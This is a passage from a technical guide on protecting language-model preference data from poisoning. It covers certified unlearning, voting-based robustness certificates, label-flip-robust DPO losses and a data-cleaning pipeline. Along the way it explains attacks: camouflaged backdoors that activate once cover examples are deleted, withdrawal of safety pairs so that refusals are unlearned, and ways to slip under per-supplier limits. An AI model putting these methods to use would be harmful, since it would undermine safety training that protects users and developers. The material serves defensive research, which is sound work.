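This must hold for every dataset and every example in it. With ε = 0.1, the ratio stays between 0.90 and 1.11, and with ε = 1, between 0.37 and 2.72. A looser version, which Guo and colleagues use in their experiments, allows a small additional difference in probability, δ.

The definition comes from privacy research, where the aim is to stop anyone from working out what the deleted example was. It is also useful against poisoning, because T can be the set of models that contain a particular backdoor. If retraining without the named examples would produce such a model 1% of the time, then with ε = 1 the updated model has the backdoor with probability at most about 2.7% plus δ.

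### The Newton step, the noise and the budget

The procedure starts from a linear model with weights w, trained to the exact minimum of its loss, where the total gradient is zero. Removing one example leaves a gradient of −Δ, where Δ is the removed example's own gradient, including its share of the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues cancel what remains with a Newton step:

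w_new = w + H^−1 Δ

H is the Hessian of the total loss on the remaining examples. The step uses an influence function to change the model rather than to score an example. It would land on the new minimum if the loss were quadratic, but the logistic loss is not, so a small gradient, called the residual, remains.

Even a tiny residual might reveal something about the deleted example, so Guo and colleagues hide it with noise. Before training, they draw a random vector b, whose entries have standard deviation σ, and add b · w to the loss. A model with residual u under the noise b exactly minimizes the loss with noise b − u. If u is small compared with σ, both versions of the noise are about equally likely, so nobody can reliably tell the updated model from a retrained one.

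The residuals accumulate with each deletion. The proof holds while the total stays below a budget:

budget = σε / c, where c = √(2 log(1.5/δ))

With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the budget is about 2.3. Once the upper bound on the total residual exceeds the budget, the developer has to retrain the model with fresh noise.

For logistic regression on n examples with features of length at most 1, the residual from one deletion is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the regularisation. With 100,000 examples and λ = 0.01, this bound is 0.1, so the budget would last for only 22 deletions. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data. It was several orders of magnitude smaller in their tests, so it allows far more deletions. Deleting examples in a batch is faster, but the worst-case bound grows with the square of the batch size. For 600 examples, it is about 36,000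 if the developer deletes them together, compared with a total of about 60 if the developer deletes them one at a time.

More noise and stronger regularisation let the model support more deletions but reduce its accuracy. On a million photographs of scenes, a model that could support more than 10,000 deletions was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. For a classifier of film reviews that used features from RoBERTa, an existing language model kept unchanged, each deletion took 0.07 seconds and retraining took about a minute.

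### Which reward models the proof covers

The proof requires a convex loss, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. It therefore covers linear models, including a linear layer on top of a network that was not trained on the private data. A reward model can have this form if the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final layer. This is the linear reward model of the earlier examples, and its loss on a pair with feature difference d is −log σ(w · d). Training it is logistic regression, so the proof applies once the developer adds regularisation and noise and scales d to a length of at most 1. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which a computer can handle easily.

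However, the frozen network must not have learned from the deleted pairs. If the developer also used those pairs for supervised fine-tuning, the frozen features would still carry the contributor's influence, and the certificate would not cover it. The certificate also does not cover a language model already trained against the old reward model. To extend the guarantee to a new language model, the developer has to repeat the reinforcement learning with the updated reward model, without using the deleted pairs in any other way.

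Most developers fine-tune the whole reward model or use DPO. Both involve non-convex losses, which Guo and colleagues say their method does not support. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) still described certified unlearning for deep networks as elusive. Work has continued since then, and *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) cites *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. But nobody appears to have published a certificate designed for DPO or for a fully fine-tuned reward model.

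Differential privacy offers a more general guarantee. It adds enough noise during training that no single example can noticeably change the result, so the developer can treat any example as already removed. It works for deep networks, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of examples removed. A total ε of 1 for 600 pairs requires an ε of about 0.0017 for each pair. In Guo and colleagues' test on photographs of house numbers, a fully private network was only 22.7% accurate at an ε of about 0.1. A certified linear layer on top of a private network reached 71.2%.

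SISA gives an exact guarantee for any type of model, because it retrains every part that was trained on the deleted data. Sharding or complete retraining is therefore the practical choice today for a developer who wants a guarantee for a fully fine-tuned reward model.

### A certificate only covers the examples that were named

All these guarantees compare the updated model with one retrained without the named examples, so they hold whether or not the developer named the right ones. Suppose the contributor used a second account to add another 400 pairs with the same trigger, and the developer names only the first 600. If retraining on the rest would produce a model free of the backdoor only 1% of the time, certified removal at ε = 0.1 guarantees that the updated model is free of it at most about 1.1% of the time. A smaller ε brings that limit closer to 1%, which makes it more certain that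 the backdoor survives. Certified robustness is a different guarantee, which limits the effect of poison that nobody has identified.

Image experiments have measured how much of a poison's effect can be removed when the defender knows only part of the poison. The researchers poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of two datasets and gave each method between one poisoned example and all of them. Across these tests, full retraining removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, SSD removed 83.41% and the researchers' own method removed 93.72%. Their method also lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41 points, compared with 5.68 for SSD.

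SSD can beat retraining, even though it is an approximate method, because a retrained model learns the backdoor again from every poisoned example still in the data. SSD instead weakens the parts of the network that the known poisoned examples rely on, and other examples with the same trigger probably rely on them too. Its advantage therefore depends on the poisoned examples resembling each other. Certified removal can't have this advantage because it has to imitate retraining.

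The number of poisoned examples a defender must find depends on the attack. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that retraining after deleting a random half of the poison had failed even against BadNet, a simple backdoor triggered by a visible patch. The defender had to find nearly all the poison when the trigger was less visible and spread across the whole image.

Δ-Influence starts from one test image that the attack affects. It repeatedly gives the image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, each time recalculating every training example's influence. Poisoned examples should lose influence each time because the change breaks their link to the test image, while the influence of clean examples should show no clear pattern. The method flags examples whose influence falls sharply under enough of the changes.

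Δ-Influence was tested with three attacks on each of two datasets. Retraining without the flagged examples brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases, while the next-best methods did so in three. But only 2% to 37% of the flagged examples were poisoned, so the developer would also lose many good ones, a serious loss if they included rare safety pairs.

The results for Witches' Brew, an attack that leaves the labels unchanged, show that which poisoned images are deleted can matter more than how many. On CIFAR-10, the method found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19.4%). Deleting the flagged set and retraining stopped the attack, but deleting the other 403 poisoned images instead left its success rate at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that the 97 account for nearly all of the effect. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the flagged set also contained about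 2,800 clean images (a precision of 3.3%).

The starting point of the search also mattered on CIFAR-10. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of an affected test image, the method found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, and the attack still succeeded every time. On the other dataset, both starting points worked. A developer who has both a suspicious pair and a harmful answer from the model should therefore start from the answer.

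In these tests, continuing to train on the remaining data removed the poison about as well as retraining, which appears to conflict with what Pawelczyk and colleagues found. The reason is unclear, but the studies used different sets of deleted examples and may have allowed different amounts of training.

### Data designed to be expensive to delete

An attacker can also exploit the removal process. Marchant and colleagues designed data that uses up the error budget quickly, so the developer has to retrain much more often. The attacker controls some user accounts, submits altered examples, and later asks for those examples to be deleted one at a time.

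The attack works because the bound on the residual grows with an example's influence on the model. Guo and colleagues had already found that oddly shaped digits were harder to remove than typical ones. Marchant and colleagues made limited changes to the features of real examples to increase the bound, and kept the labels. The table shows how many deletions a logistic regression model could handle before it needed retraining.

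| Data | Ordinary examples | Altered examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s only | 132 | 8.2 | 94% |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Human movement, from sensors | 42.2 | 9.0 | 79% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had similar data instead of the real training data. With some settings, the first deletion triggered retraining.

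Marchant and colleagues discuss several defences, each with a drawback. Stronger regularisation raised the number of deletions under attack from 8 to 512 for the 3s and 8s, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.0%. A filter could reject highly influential examples, but it would also reject some honest ones.

For preference data, this threat is limited for now. The certificate covers reward models in which only a linear layer is trained, and retraining that layer may take only minutes. The developer can also collect deletion requests and retrain once for all of them, which caps the compute needed no matter how the attacker designed the data. The attack would be more serious if someone extended certified removal to large models that take a lot of compute to retrain.

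### Deletions that activate a backdoor

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more dangerous attack called camouflaged poisoning. The attacker submits poisoned examples along with camouflage examples that cancel their effect. The trained model behaves normally and passes the developer's tests. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage examples, and removing them lets the poison take effect.

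Early versions of the attack often relied on wrong labels, which a careful developer might notice. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a version in which every image keeps its correct label and the attacker deletes only images they submitted. Two neural networks create the images. One adds a faint trigger to images from the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The other turns images from other classes into camouflage, which is designed to produce training gradients that oppose those of the backdoor.

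The attacker altered 1% of the training images to plant the backdoor and 3% to camouflage it. The attacker then had 250 camouflage images deleted from CIFAR-10 and 150 from ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label.

| Removal method | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | ImageNet-10, before | ImageNet-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
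| SISA, with two shards | 8.9% | 89.0% | 10.7% | 80.3% |
| PUMA (approximate) | 13.7% | 87.0% | 13.8% | 80.7% |
| Gradient ascent (approximate) | 12.7% | 87.9% | 14.4% | 82.1% |

The attack worked even with SISA, which removes the deleted images exactly. Better unlearning would therefore not prevent it, because the harm comes from the examples that remain. A certificate that the deleted images had been removed would still be valid when the backdoor became active.

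With the approximate methods, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by 10 to 13 points after the deletion. This might have alerted the developer, who could not have identified an attack from it because deleting the same number of clean images caused a similar drop. With SISA, accuracy fell by less than 1 point. The attack also worked when the attacker had prepared it for a different type of model or a different unlearning method.

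All these results come from images. Nobody appears to have tested camouflage on preference pairs, where the attacker could not hide a trigger in small pixel changes. The principle still applies in the linear reward model. If some pairs with a trigger favour the harmful answer and three times as many with the same trigger favour the refusal, the model gives the refusal a 75% chance of being preferred. Deleting the second group leaves nothing to counteract the backdoor. Each deleted pair would correctly favour a refusal, so neither a judge nor a person would see anything wrong with it.

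The developer's own cleaning could also activate the backdoor, without any request from the attacker, if a filter deletes the camouflage and keeps the poison.

### Handling deletion requests

An attacker can use deletion to do harm without poisoning any data. A supplier could sell 1,200 of the developer's 2,000 good safety pairs and later withdraw them all. If the developer removes them with gradient ascent, the model is trained not to refuse, because gradient ascent on a correct refusal makes that refusal less likely. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes using a related method to make models unlearn refusals on a narrow subject, and links this to wider misalignment. A developer who has to delete good safety pairs should therefore retrain without them and write replacement refusals for the same kinds of request.

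Developers often cannot refuse deletion requests. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires organisations to erase personal data on request "without undue delay". Developers can still check that the requester supplied the data, and can process requests in batches where the law allows.

Partial withdrawals deserve the most suspicion, because a camouflage attack only works if the poison remains when the camouflage is deleted. If a supplier asks to delete some of their pairs, the developer can delete all of them, and supply contracts can state in advance that the developer may do so. This would defeat the attack by Zhao and colleagues if one account submitted both the poison and the camouflage, but not if the attacker divided them between accounts.

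After each batch of deletions, the developer should repeat all the safety tests before releasing the updated model, because the earlier results no longer apply. Standard test prompts probably won't contain the trigger, but the prompts in the deleted pairs might, because camouflage has to affect the same inputs as the backdoor. The developer can run those prompts, and variations on them, through the models from before and after the deletion and look for any that the earlier model refused but the updated one complies with. If the law requires the developer to erase the prompts too, the developer has to run this test before erasing them.

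## Training so that missed poison has a limited effect

Certified removal only works on pairs the developer can identify. To guard against undetected poison, the developer can train in a way that limits how much a few bad pairs can change the model. Some of these methods offer certified robustness, a proof that a prediction will stay the same unless an attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples.

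### A vote among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts and trains one model on each, as in SISA. The models then vote on every prediction. A hash function turns each example's content into a number, which determines the part the example joins. Because this number depends only on the example itself, adding one example cannot move any other to a different part.

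Suppose the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂. An attacker who adds or deletes one example changes one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote. At worst, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by 2. The result therefore stays the same as long as:

number of examples added or deleted ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the developer has to subtract 1 from the gap first. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the data and the training, and can take over a whole model with a single example. It requires repeatable training, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data. If the dataset is within the permitted number of changes of an unpoisoned one, the vote has the same winner as it would have without the poison.

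Suppose a developer splits 50,000 preference pairs into 250 parts and trains a small reward model on the roughly 200 pairs in each. Given two answers to a new prompt, 180 models score the first higher and 70 score the second higher. The gap is 110, so the result stays the same if up to 55 votes change, or up to 54 if a tie would go to the second answer. The number of altered pairs the result can withstand depends on the hash.

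| What the attacker does | Votes it can change | Number tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or deletes a pair | 1 | 55 |
| Flips a label, and the hash ignores labels | 1 | 55 |
| Flips a label, and the hash includes labels | 2 | 27 |
| Replaces a pair with a different one | 2 | 27 |

Replacing a pair can change two parts, because the new pair may land in a different part from the old one. For label flips, the developer can avoid this by computing the hash from the prompt and the two answers in alphabetical order, so that a flipped pair stays in the same part.

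Even 55 pairs are 0.11% of the dataset, well below the 0.5% that Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned to plant a backdoor through DPO. *SAFER* mentions attacks that flipped only 0.3% of the labels. A bigger majority would not be enough, because even a unanimous vote of 250 models tolerates only 125 changes, or 0.25%. An attack that poisons 0.5% of the pairs might still fail against the vote, but the proof would not guarantee that.

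The same proof gives a more useful result if the hash uses the contributor's name instead of the pair's content. All of a contributor's pairs then go to the same part, so someone with 600 bad pairs controls only one vote. A vote of 180 to 70 therefore tolerates 55 dishonest contributors. An attacker with many accounts could still reach many parts, and the parts would differ in size.

In Levine and Feizi's tests on images, the certificates were much weaker on the harder task. On handwritten digits, at least half of the test predictions were guaranteed to withstand more than 500 added or deleted training images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are harder to classify, the guarantee for at least half of the predictions covered only nine added or deleted images.

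### How much better a defence could be

Finite Aggregation, introduced by Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, gets a stronger certificate by splitting the data into smaller parts and using each part to train several models. In the example, the developer might make 4,000 parts and train 4,000 models, each on 16 parts. Each model would still learn from about 200 pairs, and a bad pair would reach 16 of the 4,000 models, the same share as 1 in 250.

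Some of those 16 models probably vote for the runner-up already, so the attacker gains nothing by corrupting them. Finite Aggregation's certificate takes this into account, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every bad pair takes a vote from the winner. On three image datasets, Finite Aggregation increased the share of test images with a certificate by up to 3.05, 3.87 and 4.77 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy. In the preference example, if the models voted independently and in the same proportions, the vote would tolerate only about 57 changes instead of 55, and the developer would have to train 16 times as many models.

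There may be little room for a much better method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to make a certain prediction accurately, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N, give or take a constant factor. The intuition is that if N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n examples will contain one of them on average.

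The researchers proved this for a few simplified classification problems, including one in which the examples of each class form a round cloud of points. If it also holds for preference data, and a reward model needs about 200 pairs, the limit for 50,000 pairs is on the order of 250 poisoned pairs, and a unanimous vote already tolerates 125. Tolerating more poison would then require models that learn from fewer pairs. To test this idea, the researchers changed the data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, to help each model learn more from its part of the data. This doubled the certified robustness of Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

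Voting can also make collecting more data a better defense. Hilel and colleagues found that when a developer trained a single model, extra clean ratings did not force an attacker to add more poison. With voting, a developer who doubles both the data and the number of models can tolerate twice as many bad pairs, provided the votes split in the same proportions.

However, rare behaviours are a problem because n is larger for them. If 2% of the pairs teach refusal, a part with 200 pairs contains about four. Many of the models might not learn when to refuse, so the vote on a dangerous request could be close or wrong. The certificate would prove only that the poison had not changed the result.

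### From one comparison to a whole answer

The certificate applies to one comparison at a time. A language model trained against the vote learns from many thousands of comparisons, and the same 55 bad pairs could reverse every close one. Reinforcement learning also searches for answers with high scores, so it may find the cases where the poison has had an effect. The developer could train only on comparisons with a wide enough gap. Each of those labels would be the same as without the poison, but the attacker could still influence which comparisons passed the test, so there would be no guarantee about the language model's behaviour.

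Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoid this step by having language models vote on the text itself. They split HH-RLHF into 20 parts and used DPO to train a language model on each. The 20 models vote on each token (a word or part of a word) in turn. The certificate for a token assumes that all earlier tokens are unchanged, so a passage is only as secure as its least secure token.

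The table shows the results of ordinary voting for three types of model, with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

| Pairs added or deleted | Prompts whose first token is certain to stay the same | Average length of the certified opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 5.8–6.3 tokens |
| 5 | 45–70% | 1.3–2.1 tokens |
| 9 | 10–46% | 0.3–0.5 tokens |

Adding a run-off round to the vote raised the figures in the last row to 42–62% and 0.8–1.3 tokens. If Ghitu and Wicker used all roughly 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, nine pairs are less than 0.006% of the data.

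Requiring every token to stay the same is stricter than necessary, since many wording changes are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many pairs an attacker would have to change to produce a particular unsafe answer. By this standard, the certified stretch averaged 20 to 25 tokens for one changed pair and 8 to 9 for nine. It was at least 21 tokens for nine changed pairs when they assumed that the attacker had to succeed on many prompts at once, but that assumption doesn't hold for an attacker who targets only one prompt.

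### What voting costs and what it gains

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes to measure how much accuracy falls when each model learns from only part of the data. They reduced the total training time by using narrower networks for the smaller parts.

| Number of models | Correct first guess | Correct class among 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
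|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Easier tasks lost less accuracy, and choosing between two answers may be easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. To find out how many parts a dataset can support, Wang and Feizi suggest training one model on a small fraction of the data and checking its accuracy, which takes little compute. The developer in the example could train one reward model on 200 pairs before committing to 250 such models.

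Running many language models takes far more computing power. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used supervised fine-tuning to train 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose which software tool to call, with 100 examples for each copy. For the median test case, an attacker would have needed to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, about 0.5%, to make the system call a wrong tool. But a response took 150 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but still require the computing power. The copies' vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, so some of the certified choices were probably wrong.

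Voting can work well against real attacks even when the certificate is weak. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than their certificates cover. They used the attack by Fu and colleagues, which makes a model mention a chosen entity. The vote still lowered the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons with a single model, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%.

Wang and Feizi's explanation is that splitting the data leaves each part with about the same share of poisoned examples but fewer of them, and some attacks need a minimum number to work. In their tests, a backdoor with a barely visible trigger and 1,281 poisoned images succeeded 67% of the time against one model and 0.35% of the time against a vote of 16 models. With a large, obvious trigger and the same number of poisoned images, it succeeded 99% of the time against both. Voting should therefore help most against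 attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples, like the false claims that Hilel and colleagues planted, and would probably help much less against Phantom Transfer, which depended on the share.

### Correcting for random mistakes

Other methods keep a single model and change the training loss. Many of them treat wrong labels as random noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known chance ε of being flipped, and that ε is below one half. Their method, rDPO, uses this loss:

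loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(given label) − ε × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

The pair from the first section has a loss of 0.31 for the correct label and 1.31 for the flipped one. If ε is 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives 0.31, so on average the model trains as if every label were correct.

For log-linear models and data that covers the features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the noise multiplies the bound on the error by about 1/(1 − 2ε). That is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. The bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. In experiments with randomly flipped labels, on generating positive film reviews and on HH-RLHF, rDPO did better than ordinary DPO. It also did better than conservative DPO, an earlier method that adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it:

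loss = (1 − ε) × loss(given label) + ε × loss(opposite label)

Conservative DPO stops widening the gap between two answers once the model gives the preferred one a probability of 1 − ε.

Neither rDPO nor conservative DPO would stop a backdoor, because the attacker's flips are not random. In the attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues, only 0.5% of all labels were wrong, but these included every label on a prompt with the trigger. The gradient of rDPO always pushes the model towards the given label, so the model would still learn to comply when a prompt contained the trigger. With ε at 10%, conservative DPO would stop pushing the model towards the harmful answer only once the model preferred that answer with 90% probability.

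*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) allows for deliberate corruption by giving each pair its own error term δ:

probability of the given label = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

The method, R³M, also works with DPO. It assumes that δ is zero for most pairs, but a large positive δ can account for a wrong label without changing the reward model. This should work best for isolated mistakes that contradict many other pairs. Backdoor pairs are consistent with each other, so the reward model could fit them all without δ by learning the trigger.

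### Limiting the damage from chosen flips

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who can read the whole dataset and then alter any share ε of the pairs, including the answers. Its method first removes outliers and fits a reward model. It then drops the share ε of pairs whose labels are least likely under the model, refits the model, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. Two of the method's three versions then allow for the remaining uncertainty by looking for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward model consistent with the data.

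The main theorems limit how far the trained policy's average reward can fall below a target policy's. The limit depends on how well the data covers the possible answers. With the best coverage, it is nearly proportional to ε. Under two weaker assumptions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. For ε = 0.5%, these factors are 0.005, 0.07 and 0.27. They multiply terms that grow quickly with the number of features and the length of the task, so the theorems don't give a developer a usable figure for a language model. The theorems also assume that rewards are linear in known features. They limit only the loss in average reward, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could do serious harm while hardly changing that average.

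In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai published a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, based on the mathematics they had used to work out how label flips add up in DPO. They assume that the attacker can flip any labels, up to K in total, and that the developer knows K or an upper limit on it. In a log-linear model, the shift βΔψ that a flip causes in the gradient has the same length whichever label is correct, so the developer can calculate that length from poisoned data.

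Their first method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the largest possible shifts and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to find the flipped labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient stays within a fixed distance of the gradient on the full, clean dataset, and that the trained model therefore stays close to the one that clean data would have produced. For Trim-K, the distance is at most:

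(bias from deleting clean data) + K × δ/(N − K)

Here N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest shift among the pairs that remain. The proof assumes that training stays within a bounded region around the starting model, and it fails if the attacker flips more than K labels.

The bound does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Suppose N is 100,000, K is 500, the 500 largest shifts average 0.15, and the next largest is 0.10. Without any defence, 500 flips can move the average gradient by at most 500 × 0.15/100,000 = 0.00075. From the same figures, the developer can calculate a bound of 0.00175 for Trim-K. The Trim-K bound is always larger, because it allows for the loss of the deleted pairs as well as for the flips. The true bias may be much smaller, but the developer would need the clean labels to calculate it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not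 rank the methods.

The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments with 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of ranked forum replies, and a log-linear model with fixed text features. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, which Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. They measured the distance between the resulting model's choices and those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning identical choices.

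| Attack and method | Distance from the clean model |
|---|---|
| Flips with the largest shifts, ordinary DPO | 0.155 |
| Flips with the largest shifts, Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 |
| Flips with the largest shifts, Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Flips aimed at a target model, DPO with a penalty | 0.130 |
| Flips aimed at a target model, Soft-Trim-K with a penalty | 0.123 |
| Flips aimed at a target model, Trim-K with a penalty | 0.118 |

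The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Trim-K's large gain came against an attacker who flipped the same pairs that Trim-K deletes. Against an attacker with a target of their own, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%. On three datasets, including HH-RLHF, both trimming methods with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20 to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack. Most attacks that researchers have demonstrated on language models needed 5% or less.

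Trim-K might also delete good safety pairs. A refusal and a set of threats are very different answers, so their features may differ more than those of two similar helpful answers. If so, pairs that teach refusal would be among the first it deletes.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, the developer can avoid preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, has the model answer each prompt several times. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones score +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers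 more likely.

Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt, as long as one trusted developer runs all the training. But the prompts can still come from outside. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added about 200 poisoned prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, to plant a backdoor that led models to comply with harmful requests. They did not alter the checking program. A contributor to a public dataset of problems could also supply wrong solutions or faulty tests.

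Programs can check mathematics, code, factual questions with a single short answer, and simple instructions such as a word limit. They can't reliably judge whether an answer is tactful, whether it flatters the user, or whether a request is dangerous enough to refuse. A program could detect the wording of a refusal, but rewarding that wording on every prompt would teach the model to refuse harmless requests too. Using a language model as the judge would bring back the risk of a biased or compromised labeller. Developers therefore still depend on people's preferences to train some answers, such as a refusal that suggests someone to talk to when a man asks for messages to frighten his former partner.

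## Setting up a cleaning process and deciding whether it is good enough

Every filter that researchers have tested misses some kinds of poison or deletes some good pairs. A developer therefore needs a cleaning process in which a mistake at one step shows up at another, and a test of whether the result is good enough to train on.

| Step | Main choice | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Record who supplied and changed each pair | how much detail to keep | the training file contains pairs that are not in the record |
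| Limit each supplier | how many pairs one supplier may provide | many new accounts stop just short of the limit |
| Build a reference set | which trusted people write it | two halves from different sources disagree about the same pairs |
| Score the pairs | which methods to combine | the methods miss the same planted poison |
| Review the flagged pairs | which pairs people see before deletion | reviewers approve the deletion of pairs already known to be good |
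| Retrain | which control to use | removing random pairs changes the model just as much |
| Audit the finished model | which model to compare it with | the audit flags clean models about as often |

### Recording where pairs come from

The record for each pair should name who wrote the prompt, which person or model version wrote each answer, and who chose the label. It should also list every later change, including those made by the developer's own filter. The developer can then add up scores by source, undo a bad relabelling, and find every pair from a contributor who turns out to be an attacker.

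*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping such records in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. The original data carries a cryptographic signature, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. The agencies explicitly include data for RLHF. If the database fails its security check at the start of a training run, they advise the developer to abort the run and look for unauthorised changes.

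Signed records in a ledger that nobody can rewrite protect stored data from tampering and help to trace an attack after someone has noticed it. Each signature identifies who made a change, but the records do not detect poisoned data, because a dishonest annotator's flipped labels carry valid signatures too. The ledger may also conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data, so the developer should keep the text of the pairs in a separate store that allows deletion.

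### How much one supplier may provide

The developer with 100,000 preference pairs has a contributor who wrote 600 of them. A sensible limit on pairs per contributor starts from the smallest attack that someone with the same access could carry out. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a backdoor with about 212 pairs, so a limit of 100 would force a similar attacker to use at least three accounts. The developer should also limit each contributor's share of the data and apply whichever limit is lower, because some attacks depend on the number of poisoned pairs and others on their share.

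Rare categories need their own limits on each contributor's share. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, a contributor with 100 pairs has only 0.1% of the total, but 5% of the 2,000 good safety pairs if all 100 are refusals.

The same limit would not work for annotators, because the developer's 50 annotators label 1,200 pairs each and a limit of 100 would require 600 of them. Instead, the developer can have other people relabel a random tenth of each annotator's pairs. Suppose two honest annotators disagree a quarter of the time. Among 120 relabelled pairs, an honest annotator would have about 30 disagreements, give or take 5. Someone who flipped 20% of their labels would have about 42, which is worth investigating. Someone who flipped 5% would have about 33 and probably escape notice, but would have flipped only 60 labels.

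User feedback needs a delay as well as a limit. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes real poisoning campaigns against Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All of them relied on the system continuing to learn from new submissions after release. The Gmail attackers sent millions of emails. A developer who holds user ratings for a few weeks before training on them has time to notice a surge like that.

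### Choosing the reference set and the scoring methods

People who supply no training pairs should write the reference set, and few others should be able to change it. The developer can build it in two halves from different sources and score the data with each. If the two sets of scores differ on whether the same refusals help or harm, one half may contain flipped labels or lack examples of the kind of danger those refusals address. The developer also needs a separate set of verified pairs, not used in scoring, to test the filter later.

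The scoring methods should have different weaknesses. A language-model judge can miss harm not visible in the text, while an attribution filter can miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the reference set. Suppose a judge catches 60% of planted poison and an attribution filter catches 50%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 80%. If together they catch only 65%, they are mostly finding the same pairs, and the developer should look for a different second method.

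Combining two methods also increases false positives. If each wrongly flags 5% of good pairs, together they may flag almost 10%. Deleting only the pairs that both flag would cut the loss of good pairs to about 0.25%, but would catch only 30% of the poison. A reasonable compromise is to delete non-safety pairs that both methods flag and have people review every other flagged pair.

### Scores that change between training runs

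A single set of influence scores can be unreliable, because the scores can change with the order of the training data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then repeated the training with the order of two images swapped. The influence function's score for one of those images fell from 8.65 to 3.42.

Panda and colleagues also compared the examples each method selected across training runs with different random seeds. They divided the number of examples in both lists by the number in at least one, so identical lists score 1. Influence functions scored 0.57, which means that two runs agreed on about 72% of the entries if their lists were the same length. TRAK, a related method that takes less compute, scored 0.74, and their own method, f-INE, scored 0.94.

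f-INE measures how reliably someone could tell whether training had included a given example. During a single training run, it repeatedly compares the gradient of a test example with the gradients of two batches, one that contains the training example and one that does not. This produces two distributions of similarity values. If a threshold separates them with a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the score is:

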